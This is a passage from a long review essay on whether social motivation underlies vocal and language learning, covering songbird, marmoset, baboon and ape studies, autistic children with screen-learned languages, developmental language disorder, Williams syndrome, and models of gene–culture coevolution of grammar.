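*Singing, socializing, and the music effect* (West, King and Goldstein, 2003) describes a later experiment in which young males lived with females from either their own area or a distant one. The local females responded more often, and the males living with them developed mature song sooner and sang songs that females preferred. Females ignored most songs, which may be why a brief wing flick affected the males so much.

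These results don't prove that wing strokes caused the improvement. A male who already sings well may get more wing strokes, and local females may have encouraged the males in other ways. West and colleagues suggest that a wing stroke may reward a male for repeating himself rather than for the song he has just sung. West's main reservation was that the birds in the 1988 study lived in soundproof chambers, usually one male with two females, whereas wild cowbirds learn in flocks.

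In *Female Social Feedback Reveals Non-imitative Mechanisms of Vocal Learning in Zebra Finches* (2019), Samantha Carouso-Peck and Michael Goldstein isolated the effect of the timing of social feedback, using videos of a female fluffing up her feathers, a sign of arousal. Carouso-Peck's *Supplementary Data 1* (2018) shows that they tested the birds in pairs of genetic brothers. One brother saw the female fluff up in response to his own practice song, while the other saw the same displays at the same times, regardless of what he was singing. The brother whose song prompted the displays copied the father's song more accurately.

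Goldstein's group had used the same design with babies and their smiling mothers, but the finch experiment also measured lasting learning through the birds' final songs. The female's display contained no information about the father's song, so she must have helped the young male use what he already remembered. Her response may have marked his better attempts or made him more eager to practise well.

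### What happens in the brain during a lesson

Young zebra finches usually copy an adult they live with much better than a recording. *Mechanisms underlying the social enhancement of vocal learning in songbirds* (Chen, Matheson and Sakata, 2016) found that birds that spent just one day with a live tutor learned better than birds that only heard the songs. The tutored birds also paid more attention to the singing, so attention could explain the benefit, as it could in Kuhl's Mandarin experiment.

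In *A mesocortical dopamine circuit enables the cultural transmission of vocal behaviour*, Tanaka, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied how a live tutor affects a young male's brain. They first recorded neurons in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region, in young males raised without a tutor. Of 22 neurons, 18 became more active when an adult male sang nearby. The neurons didn't respond reliably to a recording of song, a silent male, a female, or a recording played while a female was present.

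Some of these neurons release dopamine into HVC, a region birds need to learn and produce song. Tanaka and colleagues interfered with this connection in several ways and compared the birds' adult songs with their tutors'.

| What the researchers did | Birds | Did they copy the song? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed dopamine fibres in HVC at about 30 days | 7 | No |
| Did the same at about 45 days, after the birds had heard plenty of song | 6 | Yes |
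| Blocked dopamine in HVC during lessons with a live tutor | 5 | No |
| Blocked it just after each lesson | 5 | Yes |
| Played a recording while stimulating the midbrain fibres in HVC | 6 | Yes, more than the birds below |
| Played a recording without effective stimulation | 6 | Little |

The groups are small, but the results fit together. Dopamine has to reach HVC while the bird is listening, and blocking it in two other regions involved in song had no such effect. Once the bird has memorised the song, it can practise successfully without this input. The young birds didn't sing during their lessons, so the dopamine wasn't rewarding anything they had sung. It marks one song, out of everything the bird hears, as worth storing, which makes this an example of selecting input, one of the three jobs a social drive can do.

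Birds with blocked dopamine watched their tutors as attentively as other birds did but failed to copy them. This is evidence against the view that a partner helps only by holding the learner's attention, and it is the closest anyone has come to finding the literal gate that Kuhl proposed. But the researchers measured attention by how long a bird stayed near the tutor without eating, drinking, preening or singing, which is a poor measure of how closely it was listening. When they silenced the midbrain region itself, the birds stopped turning towards their tutors, so the same circuit may control both attention and storage.

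A loudspeaker could also replace the tutor when the right fibres were stimulated. Theofanopoulou and colleagues write that young finches can also learn from recordings they play by pecking a key, and that blindfolded finches learn some song from a tutor who grooms or pecks them. Song learning therefore doesn't depend simply on seeing another bird.

No one knows whether human infants have a similar circuit. HVC helps birds produce song, but the infants in Kuhl's study only had to hear a difference between two consonants. Theofanopoulou and colleagues point out that learning to hear speech sounds probably uses different pathways from learning to make them.

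### A bird that grades its own song

Byrnes's hypothetical bird had a circuit that scored its attempts at singing, and real zebra finches seem to have something similar. Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, measured dopamine in another part of the song system, Area X, while young males practised. Dopamine rose when a syllable was closer to the bird's eventual adult version than its recent attempts, and fell when it was further away. This reward is endogenous and doesn't require a response from a listener.

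An audience can change what the reward system responds to. In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) found that dopamine neurons in adult male songbirds responded to mistakes in song when the birds sang alone. When the males courted a female, the neurons responded less to mistakes and more to her calls. Social and private rewards can therefore share a pathway. If infants work in a similar way, replies could have a strong effect on them even though they babble mostly to nobody.

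### Making a bird more or less sociable

The experiments so far changed the company a bird kept or the signals it got during lessons. A more direct test of social motivation is to change how much a bird wants company. Baran describes work, including her own, on vasotocin, a chemical messenger related to oxytocin that influences social behaviour in birds. Researchers injected zebra finch chicks two to eight days after hatching with either vasotocin or a drug that blocks one of its receptors. Males given vasotocin later took more interest in their parents and copied their father's song better than untreated males, while males given the blocker took less interest and copied worse. The more a bird associated with its parents at 30 days, the better its adult song tended to be.

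The injections came weeks before the birds began to learn song, so this is some of the best evidence that general social motivation can affect vocal learning. But vasotocin also affects stress responses and water balance, and it may have changed the developing song circuits directly. Baran doubts that anyone will be able to separate the effects on the brain from the effects of spending more time with the family.

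Theofanopoulou and colleagues hypothesized in 2017 that oxytocin provides the social motivation for vocal learning in both songbirds and humans. It might act directly on song or speech circuits, or indirectly by stimulating dopamine neurons that supply them. Much of their evidence came from other animals. For example, infant mice that lack the gene for oxytocin call less when separated from their mothers, but mice don't learn their calls in the way finches do. In zebra finches, the song region HVC has more oxytocin receptors than the surrounding tissue, while another song region has fewer. The team knew of no one who had checked for these receptors in the speech regions of the human brain.

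Pilgeram, Baran and colleagues later tested the idea in birds in *Oxytocin receptor antagonism during early vocal learning reduces song preference and imitation* (2023). Each young male had lessons from two unfamiliar adults. He received a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors before lessons with one, and a harmless injection before lessons with the other. The young males later preferred to hear the song of the tutor they had met without the drug, and their own songs resembled his more. Because every bird experienced both conditions, differences in talent or upbringing can't explain the result. The drug also made the birds approach and attend to the tutor less, so oxytocin seems to affect whom a young finch learns from.

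The Bengalese finch, the domesticated descendant of the white-rumped munia, sings a more variable song than its wild relative, although people in Japan bred it for its plumage and parenting. Kazuo Okanoya and others suggest that a safer, less stressful life allowed the song to become more complex. This resembles the proposal that humans domesticated themselves by favouring friendlier companions. But female finches may also have preferred complex songs, and we can't tell from one domesticated species which change came first.

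### Marmosets that grow up faster when answered

Monkeys are much more closely related to us than finches are, but biologists long thought experience hardly affects monkey calls. Squirrel monkeys and macaques develop fairly normal calls even if they grow up deaf or isolated.

Marmosets appear to be a partial exception. In their first two months, their noisy infant calls give way to a clear whistle, the *phee*, which adults use to keep in contact. In 2017, Daniel Takahashi, Asif Ghazanfar and their colleagues tested whether parents' replies affect this change. A computer played recordings of a parent's phee in response to infant twins' calls, replying to one twin much more often than the other. That twin produced mature calls sooner. The difference wasn't due to growth, and extra practice can't easily explain it either, because the twins called about equally often. The experiment included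 only a few pairs of twins.

A Cornell press release, *Imperceptible movements guide juvenile zebra finch song development* (2019), lists marmosets with humans, zebra finches and cowbirds as the four species known to learn their sounds with social guidance. Sceptics object that the marmosets didn't learn a new sound. Both twins developed the phee call typical of their species, and replies only affected how soon they did. By contrast, a zebra finch raised without a tutor develops an abnormal song, and a child learns whichever language it hears, such as Japanese or Kaluli.

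The marmosets seem to have learned something, since their experience changed their calls. But the change is closer to the effect the smiling mothers had on their babies' babbling than to learning a language. Syal and Finlay could reply that marmosets have the motive but lack the vocal circuit. In songbirds and humans, a specialised pathway runs from the front part of the brain to the neurons that control the voice, and Theofanopoulou and colleagues describe this pathway as absent or very limited in other primates. The reply is plausible, but it means the motive alone doesn't determine which species learn.

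### Paying baboons to copy

Social motives might also affect how a language gets its structure. When learners copy one another in a chain, patterns that are easy to learn survive and the rest disappear, as in the simulations that Arnon and colleagues discuss. But each learner needs a reason to copy. Children seem to copy partly to be like other people. Baboons may not care about being like others, so Nicolas Claidière, Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby and Joël Fagot rewarded them with food for copying.

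In their 2014 experiment, a baboon saw a grid of 16 squares on a touchscreen, with four squares briefly coloured, and then had to touch those four. It got food if at least three of its touches were right. The first baboon in each chain got random patterns, and the squares each baboon touched, mistakes included, became the patterns for the next. After 12 baboons, the patterns were much more regular, with the four squares often joined in a line, a block or an L-shape, and the animals reproduced them more accurately. Different chains also developed different sets of patterns, a little like separate traditions.

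The baboons created a system without intending to. Each made mistakes that tended towards shapes it found easier, and these mistakes accumulated along the chain. An outside reward can evidently partly substitute for a human child's wish to copy. However, the patterns had no meaning, so the experiment doesn't show how baboons might combine meanings, as speakers do in a sentence.

In a 2019 follow-up, Carmen Saldana and colleagues rewarded baboons and children for *avoiding* the squares that the previous participant had touched. Performance still improved along the chains, and regular patterns still emerged. So structure can arise without a reward for copying, as long as each learner's behaviour depends on the last one's and the learners share some biases. The social drive may keep such a chain going in human communities, but it doesn't supply the biases that shape what learners pass on.

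### Apes that ask and children who tell

Captive apes have been rewarded for communicating, and have had much more human company than baboons using touchscreens. In the 1970s, Herbert Terrace's group taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, and other groups taught chimpanzees and bonobos to sign or to point to symbols on a board. Several apes learned more than a hundred symbols, which they used mostly to get things such as food, a tickle or a trip outdoors. When Patricia Greenfield and Sue Savage-Rumbaugh analysed the symbol combinations of Kanzi, a famously able bonobo, they classified about 96% as requests.

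Young children make plenty of requests too, but they also say "doggy" when they only want someone else to notice the dog. The experiments on pointing suggest that infants want to share their interest before they can say much.

Training could explain some of the difference, since apes that are given food for the right sign will learn to use signs to get food. But Kanzi learned his first symbols without lessons, while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother, and he still mostly made requests. Heidi Lyn and colleagues replied in 2011 that language-trained apes do make comments, though less often than children, and that earlier researchers had overlooked some of them.

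Wild apes sometimes seem to share information as well. Chimpanzees in Uganda gave more alarm calls about a snake when companions hadn't yet seen it. In 2022, researchers described an adult chimpanzee holding out a leaf to her mother, apparently just to show it to her. This single incident has other possible explanations, but it suggests that the human drive is a stronger version of something older. The essay *Why do we want to talk?* proposes that this drive originates in the limbic system, which deals with emotion. Parts of that system, including the amygdala, are organised differently in humans and other primates. This difference is compatible with humans having a stronger wish to communicate, but anatomy alone can't show that they do.

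### Motive or ability?

Years of food and praise did not teach apes language, which suggests that they lack more than the motive to learn it. Nim kept producing short, repetitive strings, and his longest ones added emphasis rather than information. The review *Investigating the role of the left inferior frontal gyrus in language evolution* (2026) likewise describes other primates as anatomically ready for speech and able to learn simple sequences, but limited in processing nested structures. Food didn't remove that limit in the macaques that needed tens of thousands of trials.

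Lack of ability can't be the whole explanation either. Saying "doggy" to point out a dog takes no grammar, and an ape with a hundred symbols could do the equivalent as often as it liked. Kanzi rarely commented on things, even though he understood a lot of speech. In a test with several hundred unfamiliar spoken requests, such as putting one object in another, he did about as well as a two-year-old girl.

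Apes therefore seem to differ from us in both respects, which fits the weak form of the social-motivation hypothesis better than the strong one. The difference between male and female zebra finches also fits the weak form better. Females grow up in the same nests as males, hear the same songs and live in the same flocks, but they never learn to sing because their song circuits develop differently from those of males.

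Still, motive and ability may not be separate in a growing animal. A young ape that rarely wants to tell others anything gets little practice, and after ten years it will look as if it has little ability. The vasotocin injections made some finch chicks more interested in their families before they had learned any song. Nobody has tried anything comparable with an infant ape, so we can only guess how much better it would communicate if it wanted to.

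## Can language come without social motivation, or fail despite it?

Researchers can't raise or lower a child's interest in people, as they did with finch chicks, but natural differences between children provide a rougher test. If social drives are necessary for language, children who lack them should not learn to talk. The evidence against this comes mainly from autism. If the drives are sufficient, children who have them should learn to talk normally as long as they hear enough speech. The evidence against this is that sociable children with developmental language disorder have lasting trouble with language, and very sociable children with Williams syndrome start talking late.

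Neither test is conclusive. Autism can test whether language requires social drives only if autistic children lack those drives, which some psychologists deny. A sociable child who has trouble learning in general doesn't refute the hypothesis, because even its strong form is that children have a good general-purpose learning system as well as the drives.

### Learning words without following the speaker

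Kissine (2021), in *Autism, constructionism, and nativism*, argues that children can learn language without much social interaction. He argues against constructionism, the family of theories that includes Tomasello's. Constructionists think children build up grammar from particular utterances, which they understand by working out what the speaker is attending to and intends.

Autistic people find this kind of perspective-taking hard throughout their lives. By the end of their first year, infants later diagnosed with autism tend to look and smile at people less than other infants do, and they almost never direct their babbling at anyone. Yet about 70% of autistic people eventually learn to use language in daily life. At least half start late, usually after the age of three. Kissine accepts that their social difficulties probably cause the delay, but doubts that they must overcome these difficulties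 before learning to talk.

He draws on experiments in which an adult names one new object while the child is looking at another. Typical two-year-olds usually follow the adult's gaze to the right object, while many autistic children attach the word to the object they are looking at themselves. But the researchers had matched the two groups on vocabulary, so the autistic children had learned about as many words as the others, apparently with less help from other people's gaze. They may have taken longer, since matching on vocabulary usually means comparing autistic children with younger ones.

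### Five boys who spoke like cartoons

People in Tunisia talk to each other in Tunisian Arabic. They use Modern Standard Arabic for writing, religion and formal speeches, and many children's cartoons are in it too. The two differ in sounds, vocabulary and grammar. For example, the Standard word for "door" is *bābun* as a subject and *bāban* as an object, while Tunisian Arabic uses *bāb* for both. Children normally master Standard Arabic only after years of school.

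Clinicians in Monastir had noticed that some of their young autistic patients used Standard Arabic in conversation. Kissine, Luffin and colleagues (2018), in *Noncolloquial Arabic in Tunisian Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, recorded seven of these children talking for about ten minutes with an adult who spoke only Tunisian Arabic. In five of them, all boys aged 5 to 10, between 39% and 68% of utterances were wholly or partly in Standard Arabic. The boys sometimes put Standard endings on Tunisian words, so they weren't just reciting lines. None of them could have learned Standard Arabic at school, so the researchers inferred that they had learned it from television.

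Some children use a language that nobody around them speaks, which psychologists call *unexpected bilingualism*. Kissine describes a Bulgarian girl who had learned German from television by age nine, and a 12-year-old Belgian boy who watched English videos and insisted on speaking English to his French-speaking family. The boy scored the same on standard tests of both languages, though below average for his age. Such cases are surprising because typical infants learn little from video, and hearing children whose deaf parents relied on television to teach them speech were severely delayed.

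Goldberg and Abbot-Smith, in *The Constructionist Approach Offers a Useful Lens on Language Learning*, reply that the Tunisian boys were not cut off from social learning. Each held a conversation, which takes some skill and interest in sharing attention. They also understood Tunisian Arabic, since they answered questions in it, and must have learned that from people. Standard Arabic was therefore, in their view, an extra language. A child who already understands one variety of Arabic can guess much of what a cartoon character means, and can learn from characters talking to each other, as two-year-olds learn words by overhearing adults. Goldberg and Abbot-Smith think the only unusual part was that the boys used Standard Arabic in conversation, and suggest they hadn't noticed that people don't talk like that outside cartoons.

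In *Facing the complexity of language in autism*, Kissine (2021) replies that taking part in a conversation doesn't prove that someone is following the other person's perspective. Autistic children often talk willingly, but about their own interests and with less regard for what the listener has just said. He also points out that the data don't show which kind of Arabic the boys learned first.

He is right about the order, but the uncertainty weakens his own case as much as his critics'. The boys had heard people speaking a closely related language all their lives, so their Standard Arabic can't show that a child could learn a first language from a screen alone. The evidence that the boys were autistic is also stronger for some than for others. One boy scored below the usual cutoff on two of the three parts of a diagnostic interview, and another fell just below the cutoff on a separate rating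 scale. Kissine and Luffin's team concede that five cases can't support a firm conclusion about learning from passive exposure.

### Can a screen come first?

Some autistic children may say their first words in a language they learned from screens. Dumont, Belenger and colleagues, in *Enhanced pitch discrimination in autistic children with unexpected bilingualism*, found that 12 of 46 autistic children from French-speaking homes in Belgium had learned English from screens. The parents of six said that their child's first words had been in English only, or in English and French together. The parents were recalling events from years earlier, however, and the children had also heard French at home. On tests where the average for their age is 100, the children averaged 74 in French and 65 in English.

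In a larger study, *Early manifestations of unexpected bilingualism in minimally verbal autism*, Gagnon, Ostrolenk and Mottron (2026) questioned the caregivers of 296 children who were just starting to talk or hardly talked at all. The children were aged two to six and lived in a mostly French-speaking part of Canada. Among them, 119 were autistic, 102 had other diagnoses and 75 were typically developing. Just over half of the autistic children spoke very little. The researchers counted a child as unexpectedly bilingual if the child named letters or numbers in a language that nobody around them spoke.

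In *Unexpected bilingualism is surprisingly common among young autistic children* (Dolan, 2026), 38.7% of the autistic children were unexpectedly bilingual by this measure, compared with 14.7% and 12% of the other two groups. The paper reports that autistic children were 4.38 times more likely than typical children to qualify, which appears to be an odds ratio, since the rate itself is only about three times as high. Caregivers said the children had picked up the words entirely from videos, television and games.

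This shows that children who barely speak can learn words from a screen, but naming letters and counting to ten in English don't require grammar. Mottron told Dolan that he and his colleagues hadn't followed the children past six, so they don't yet know whether this early learning leads to language. About one in eight typical children also learned words from a screen. *Screen language dominance*, a case study, cites evidence from Swedish preschools that typical children may also use English in everyday conversation, and argues that researchers can't yet call learning a language from screens unique to autism.

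### A motive that isn't social

If some children do learn much of a language from recordings, something has to keep them listening. Kissine reports that the Bulgarian girl seemed to enjoy German for its structure rather than for the chance to talk to anyone. The same seemed true of Christopher, a man with autistic traits who learned many foreign languages, preferably from written material. Both had a strong motive for learning languages, even if it wasn't social.

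An interest in patterned material could serve all three functions of a social drive. It selects input; caregivers told Dumont and her colleagues that their children watched favourite clips hundreds of times. Many autistic children also practise by repeating phrases they heard earlier, often from cartoons, and Kissine suggests that this helps them work out the sounds of the language. A recording never varies, so it gives the child a fixed standard to match.

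Some of these children may also be unusually good at finding the patterns that grammar depends on. In *She often runs*, the ending of the verb depends on *she*, with another word in between. Dumont, Belenger and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Unexpected Bilingualism in Autism*, tested this kind of learning with strings of three made-up words, in which the first word predicted the third. Children pressed one button when they heard a target word and another when they didn't, and responded faster as they learned to anticipate it. Eleven autistic children who had learned English from screens sped up more quickly than both other autistic children and non-autistic children. The group is tiny, and the skill may have come from years of studying English without help, rather than being what helped them learn it. Still, the result suggests how a child could learn some grammar without working out what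 a speaker intends.

This doesn't mean grammar is innate. Kissine himself says that a constructionist could accept learning without interaction and still reject innate grammar. Goldberg and Abbot-Smith ask nativists why 20–30% of autistic people never acquire functional language if autism leaves innate grammar intact, and how the rest acquire it if autism damages that grammar. Nativists can easily answer the first question, because even an innate grammar requires attention and input, and some autistic children have great difficulty attending to speech and processing it.

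### Starting to talk and talking well

The two sides also disagree about what joint attention predicts. Goldberg and Abbot-Smith cite Anderson and colleagues (2007), who followed children from age two to nine and found that joint attention was a strong predictor of language. Kissine replies that they conflate whether a child starts to talk with how far the child's language then develops. In Anderson's data, autistic children with poor joint attention were more likely to remain mostly nonverbal. Among those who did talk, joint attention didn't distinguish children with limited speech from those with typical language, and it didn't predict how fast their language grew, whereas nonverbal intelligence did.

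Kissine, Saint-Denis and Mottron (2023), in *Language acquisition can be truly atypical in autism*, looked for the same pattern in 71 studies. They sorted each study by what it suggested about autistic children:

- In 28 studies, joint attention predicted language beyond the level of a typical two-year-old.
- In 20, it predicted only the first steps, such as having a few words.
- In 23, it had no clear link with language, or some children learned to talk despite very little joint attention.

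The reviewers used the most cautious estimate from each study, but many of the first 28 studies had weaknesses. Half didn't control for nonverbal intelligence, which could improve both language and joint attention, and 11 included children with a less definite diagnosis. The reviewers considered the support unequivocal in only two of the 28. They conclude that joint attention helps language get started, but that some autistic children may learn to talk without it.

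The counts are weak evidence. A study can find no link because it is too small, or because its participants all have so little joint attention that they barely differ. The two reviewers who sorted the studies had also already argued that autistic children can learn language in an unusual way. However, some of the studies that found no clear link had between 90 and 180 participants, so small samples can't explain all of these findings.

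Experiments that try to improve joint attention should be more informative than correlations. Therapists can increase joint attention in autistic children, but in a 2020 meta-analysis cited in the review, developmental programmes of this kind had no significant overall effect on language. This counts somewhat against the idea that joint attention gets language started, though an average across many children could hide a benefit for those about to say their first words.

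### Being uninterested and looking uninterested

In 2012, Coralie Chevallier and her colleagues published their social motivation theory of autism, which links joint attention, a behavior, to what a child wants. They proposed that autistic children find other people less rewarding from early in life, and therefore pay less attention to people, get less practice at understanding them, and end up with difficulties in social thinking. If this is right, autism is a fairly direct test of whether language needs a social drive.

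Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar rejected this interpretation in 2019. They examined four behaviours that people often take as signs of indifference: avoiding eye contact, seldom pointing, making repetitive movements and echoing other people's words. Each can have another cause. Some autistic people say eye contact is painful, or that they listen better when they look away. A child may echo a phrase because that is the best way they have to keep a conversation going. Many autistic people also say they want friends and are lonely.

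Their argument against inferring motives from behaviour alone is convincing, but self-reports can't settle what infants want. People who can describe their wishes in detail have learned language, and they may have been the children most interested in others. Brain imaging hasn't clearly supported Chevallier's theory either. A 2018 meta-analysis by Clements and colleagues found that autistic people's brains responded unusually to both social rewards and non-social ones such as money, so the difference may not be specific to social rewards.

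Social motivation also doesn't explain well how autistic people understand conversation. Some supporters of Chevallier's theory suggest that autistic people miss a speaker's meaning because they aren't motivated to engage. Kissine notes that autistic people often understand indirect requests but struggle with irony, which requires keeping track of what the speaker really believes. A general lack of interest in people should affect how well they understand both.

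If Jaswal and Akhtar are right, autism is much weaker evidence about whether language learning requires social drives. The Belgian boy who spoke English to his family was at least speaking to them. Children like him may want contact but have trouble following gaze and working out intentions. If so, they show that language can develop despite poor social skills. That would still be a problem for Tomasello, whose account relies on those skills, but less of one for someone who thinks children mainly need to find people interesting.

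### Sociable children who struggle with grammar

About 7% of children have developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language that has no obvious cause such as deafness, autism or intellectual disability. Those who speak English often have trouble with verb endings. Mabel Rice, Kenneth Wexler and Patricia Cleave reported in 1995 that affected five-year-olds left out tense markers, saying things like *he walk* for *he walked*, more often than younger children whose sentences were equally long. So these children aren't simply going through the usual stages late.

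Most of them seem to want company as much as other children do. Many have trouble making friends, but they may hang back because they can't follow fast playground talk. The evidence for typical sociability is partly circular, though, because clinicians normally give a child with marked social difficulties a different diagnosis. A milder lack of social interest could also go unnoticed.

This disorder is strong evidence that wanting to talk and having people to talk to aren't enough for typical grammar, but it doesn't show what else a child needs. Heather van der Lely argued that some affected children have a problem with grammar alone, as one might expect if grammar had its own innate basis. Others find that children with the disorder also have weak memory for speech sounds. Kissine adds that these children probably have trouble learning statistical patterns, whereas two meta-analyses found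 no such impairment in autistic people. On that account, children with the disorder have the drives but lack a good general-purpose learning system, which is compatible with the strong form of the hypothesis.

### Very friendly and late to talk

People with Williams syndrome lack roughly 25 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. They usually have mild to moderate intellectual disability and great difficulty with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks. They are exceptionally friendly, even to strangers, and many speak fluently as adults. Tests found that their grammar was seldom better than that of younger children at the same mental level, although some psychologists had earlier presented them as proof that grammar can develop normally in someone with low general intelligence.

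Children with Williams syndrome are strongly attracted to people, but their first words usually come late, so this attraction is not enough to make children talk early. Nancy Singer Harris and colleagues reported in 1997 that toddlers with Williams syndrome were as far behind in vocabulary as toddlers with Down syndrome, although older children with Williams syndrome did better at grammar. Carolyn Mervis and Jacquelyn Bertrand also found that children with Williams syndrome began naming objects before pointing at them, the reverse of the usual order.

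Their attraction to people may even hinder language learning. In 2002, Emily Laing, Annette Karmiloff-Smith and their colleagues reported that toddlers with Williams syndrome did well in face-to-face games but were poor at sharing attention to an object. A child who keeps gazing at her father's face won't see the colander in his hands. Liking people and wanting to share an interest in things with them therefore seem to be separate drives, and only the first is clearly strong in these children. They also learn slowly in general, which could delay their first words regardless of their motivation.

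### How much can exceptions prove?

A single well-documented child, however unusual, can refute a claim about what all children need. Clinicians picked out the Tunisian boys because their speech was striking. That doesn't weaken the boys as counterexamples, but it limits what their cases can show about how common such learning is and whether other children go through the same steps.

The autism cases are good evidence that a child can learn a good deal of a language without conversing in it. They don't completely rule out a need for social drives, because nobody has shown that any of these children lacked such drives, and all of them grew up among people who talked to them. They are also weak evidence of what typical children do. A fascination with patterns might replace a social drive in some autistic children while most children rely on their interest in people, just as blind people can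 read by touch while sighted people use their eyes.

Supporters of the weak form of the hypothesis should therefore claim a little less than they usually do. A child needs some motive to keep attending to speech and trying it out. In most children that motive is probably social, but it may not have to be. Children with developmental language disorder show that gaps in grammar can remain even when the motive is strong.

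## Can social drives account for grammar?

English-speaking children learn to turn statements into questions, so that *The dog is hungry* becomes *Is the dog hungry?* A child who has heard many such pairs could reasonably conclude that speakers move the first *is* to the front.

This first-*is* rule fails on *The dog that is barking is hungry*. The first *is* belongs to *that is barking*, which only identifies the dog, and moving it gives the ungrammatical *Is the dog that barking is hungry?* English speakers move the *is* of the main clause and ask *Is the dog that is barking hungry?* To do this, they must treat *the dog that is barking* as one unit, however long it is, and find the verb that goes with it. The main-clause rule therefore depends on how words group together rather than on their order.

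Chomsky made questions like this the best-known example of the poverty of the stimulus. Both rules work for simple sentences, and most of the questions children hear are simple, yet children rarely seem to use the first-*is* rule. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five ask a doll questions, such as whether the boy who was watching Mickey Mouse was happy. The children made plenty of mistakes, such as adding an extra *is*, but none simply moved the first *is*. Ben Ambridge and colleagues later found that children occasionally made this error in questions with *can*.

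### What a wish to be understood leaves open

Suppose a girl asks her father *Is the dog that barking is hungry?* She has moved the first *is* to the front, rather than the *is* of the main clause. Her father understands her and says yes, just as he would have if she had asked correctly, so his answer doesn't teach her which rule is right. Her interest in people exposes her to more questions, but nearly all of them fit both rules, and practice only makes her more fluent in the rule she has already chosen.

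A child's wish to talk like other people looks more promising, because it would make her drop the first-*is* rule if she noticed people breaking it. But until she hears a sentence that distinguishes the rules, either one lets her talk like everyone around her.

Levinson proposes that syntax draws on the way people organise conversation, and conversations do contain nesting. When a customer asks for a beer, the barman may ask her age, and she has to answer before he responds to her request. A child who can follow such exchanges has some experience of one unit inside another. However, these exchanges give her no evidence that the rule for forming questions depends on such units.

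She therefore needs something besides the drive. It could be more informative speech, a learning bias, or a language whose history has made its rules easy for children to guess.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that children probably hear sentences that show which rule is correct. Julie Legate and Charles Yang then checked transcripts of adults talking to children and found that fewer than one question in a thousand was of this kind. Nobody knows whether children can learn the rule from so few examples.

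Children may also find indirect evidence in other sentences. In 2011, Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier reported using a computer program to compare several types of grammar for simplicity and fit to the speech that adults addressed to one child. A grammar with phrases inside phrases scored best, although the speech contained none of the crucial questions. Robert Berwick, Chomsky and two colleagues replied, correctly, that a child could know that sentences contain phrases and still form questions by a rule based on word order. Perfors and her colleagues had also included nested grammars among the program's options and set it to favor simple ones, which amounts to a learning bias, though not one specific to language. Some neural networks trained on text also learn the main-clause rule, depending on their design and training.

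### Why genes may not have caught up with grammar

If children need a bias, evolution might have supplied one as specific as the rule. Pinker and Paul Bloom suggested that it did so through the *Baldwin effect*, in which animals first learn a useful behaviour and natural selection then favours genes that make it easier to learn. People who learned the local grammar faster would have had more children, and over many generations much of that grammar would have become innate.

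Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009), in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution*, argued that languages change too fast for genes to adapt to them. In their model, as Smith (2018) explains in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, each feature of a language has two possible forms, and a learner guesses until it finds the right one. A learner with a neutral gene guesses evenly and needs two tries on average. A learner whose gene makes it guess one form 80% of the time needs an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries if the language has that form, but 1/0.2 = 5 if it has the other.

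| Chance of guessing the favoured form | Average tries if the language has it | Average tries if it doesn't | How often the language must have it for the bias to save time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (neutral) | 2 | 2 | – |
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 | More than 80% of the time |
| 95% | 1.05 | 20 | More than 95% of the time |
| 100% | 1 | Never learns | Always |

The last column follows from the others. If the gene favours a form with probability *b*, and the language has that form for a fraction *p* of the time, the bias saves time on average when *p*/*b* + (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*) < 2. For any *b* between one half and 1, this simplifies to *p* > *b*, so a stronger bias needs a more stable language to save time.

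Over 500 simulated generations, biased genes became dominant when the language stayed fixed, and neutral genes became dominant when it changed at least as fast as the genes. Real languages change quickly. Hindi, Danish and Welsh all come from one language spoken within the past 10,000 years. *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* concludes that the genetic basis for learning language is mostly older than language, and that languages have adapted to human brains rather than the reverse.

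The model is weighted against biased genes, because a wrong guess harms a learner much more than a right one helps. *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations* (de Boer and Thompson, 2018) made the harm and benefit equal and let biased learners influence how the language changed. In a population of 500 whose language changed about every ten generations, a new biased gene was still about a third as likely to take over as it would have been without cultural change. With 15,000 people and a change every two generations, it was roughly a tenth as likely. Hunter-gatherer language groups average about 1,500 people, so fast change makes innate grammar less likely to evolve but doesn't rule it out.

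*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* reports another objection, from Számadó and colleagues, that evolution can cope with fast-changing targets, since immune systems keep up with most germs. But an immune system does this by adapting to germs it has never encountered, so it is a better analogy for a flexible learner than for one born with a particular grammar.

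A nativist can also answer that the important principles are the ones that never change. If every language forms questions by structure, that principle was never a moving target. Chater, writing with Cecilia Heyes and Dominic Dwyer, calls this circular, because the Baldwin effect was supposed to explain how such principles became universal. This is a good reply to Pinker and Bloom, but it matters less to Chomsky, who thinks that Merge arose through a small genetic change rather than gradual adaptation to the languages people already spoke. The moving-target argument is therefore strongest against a detailed innate grammar full of arbitrary rules, and it hardly affects a general preference for structure, which is all that the question about the dog requires.

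### What selection may have changed instead

A gene that makes infants more interested in voices remains useful when the language around them changes. Heyes, Chater and Dwyer argue in *Sinking In* (2020) that this is typical of the Baldwin effect. They think it mostly changes what feeds into learning and how animals act on what they learn, including perception, attention, motivation and control of movement, while the central processes of memory and inference stay much the same.

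Their clearest human example is fear of snakes. Psychologists once thought people had a special mechanism for learning such fears, but later experiments rarely found that people learn to fear snakes faster than harmless things. But snakes attract attention before any learning. Infants of six to nine months show a larger drop in heart rate when they watch snakes than when they watch elephants, a sign of attention rather than fear. More attention would give a child more chances to learn the fear by ordinary means.

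Heyes and colleagues expect that selection improved our control of the tongue and breath and our ability to hear rapid speech sounds, because every spoken language requires them. They also report that humans are more socially motivated than chimpanzees and more likely to choose social activities over solitary ones. They think this motivation probably made our ancestors better imitators, even if it evolved for other reasons, such as cooperation and care.

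Their argument makes inherited social drives plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. They list as an open question whether the motive to align with other people evolved through the Baldwin effect. They also acknowledge that the animal experiments don't prove that evolution left central learning unchanged. Even if evolution changed only motives and attention, that wouldn't explain why children choose the main-clause rule.

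### How a slight preference can become universal

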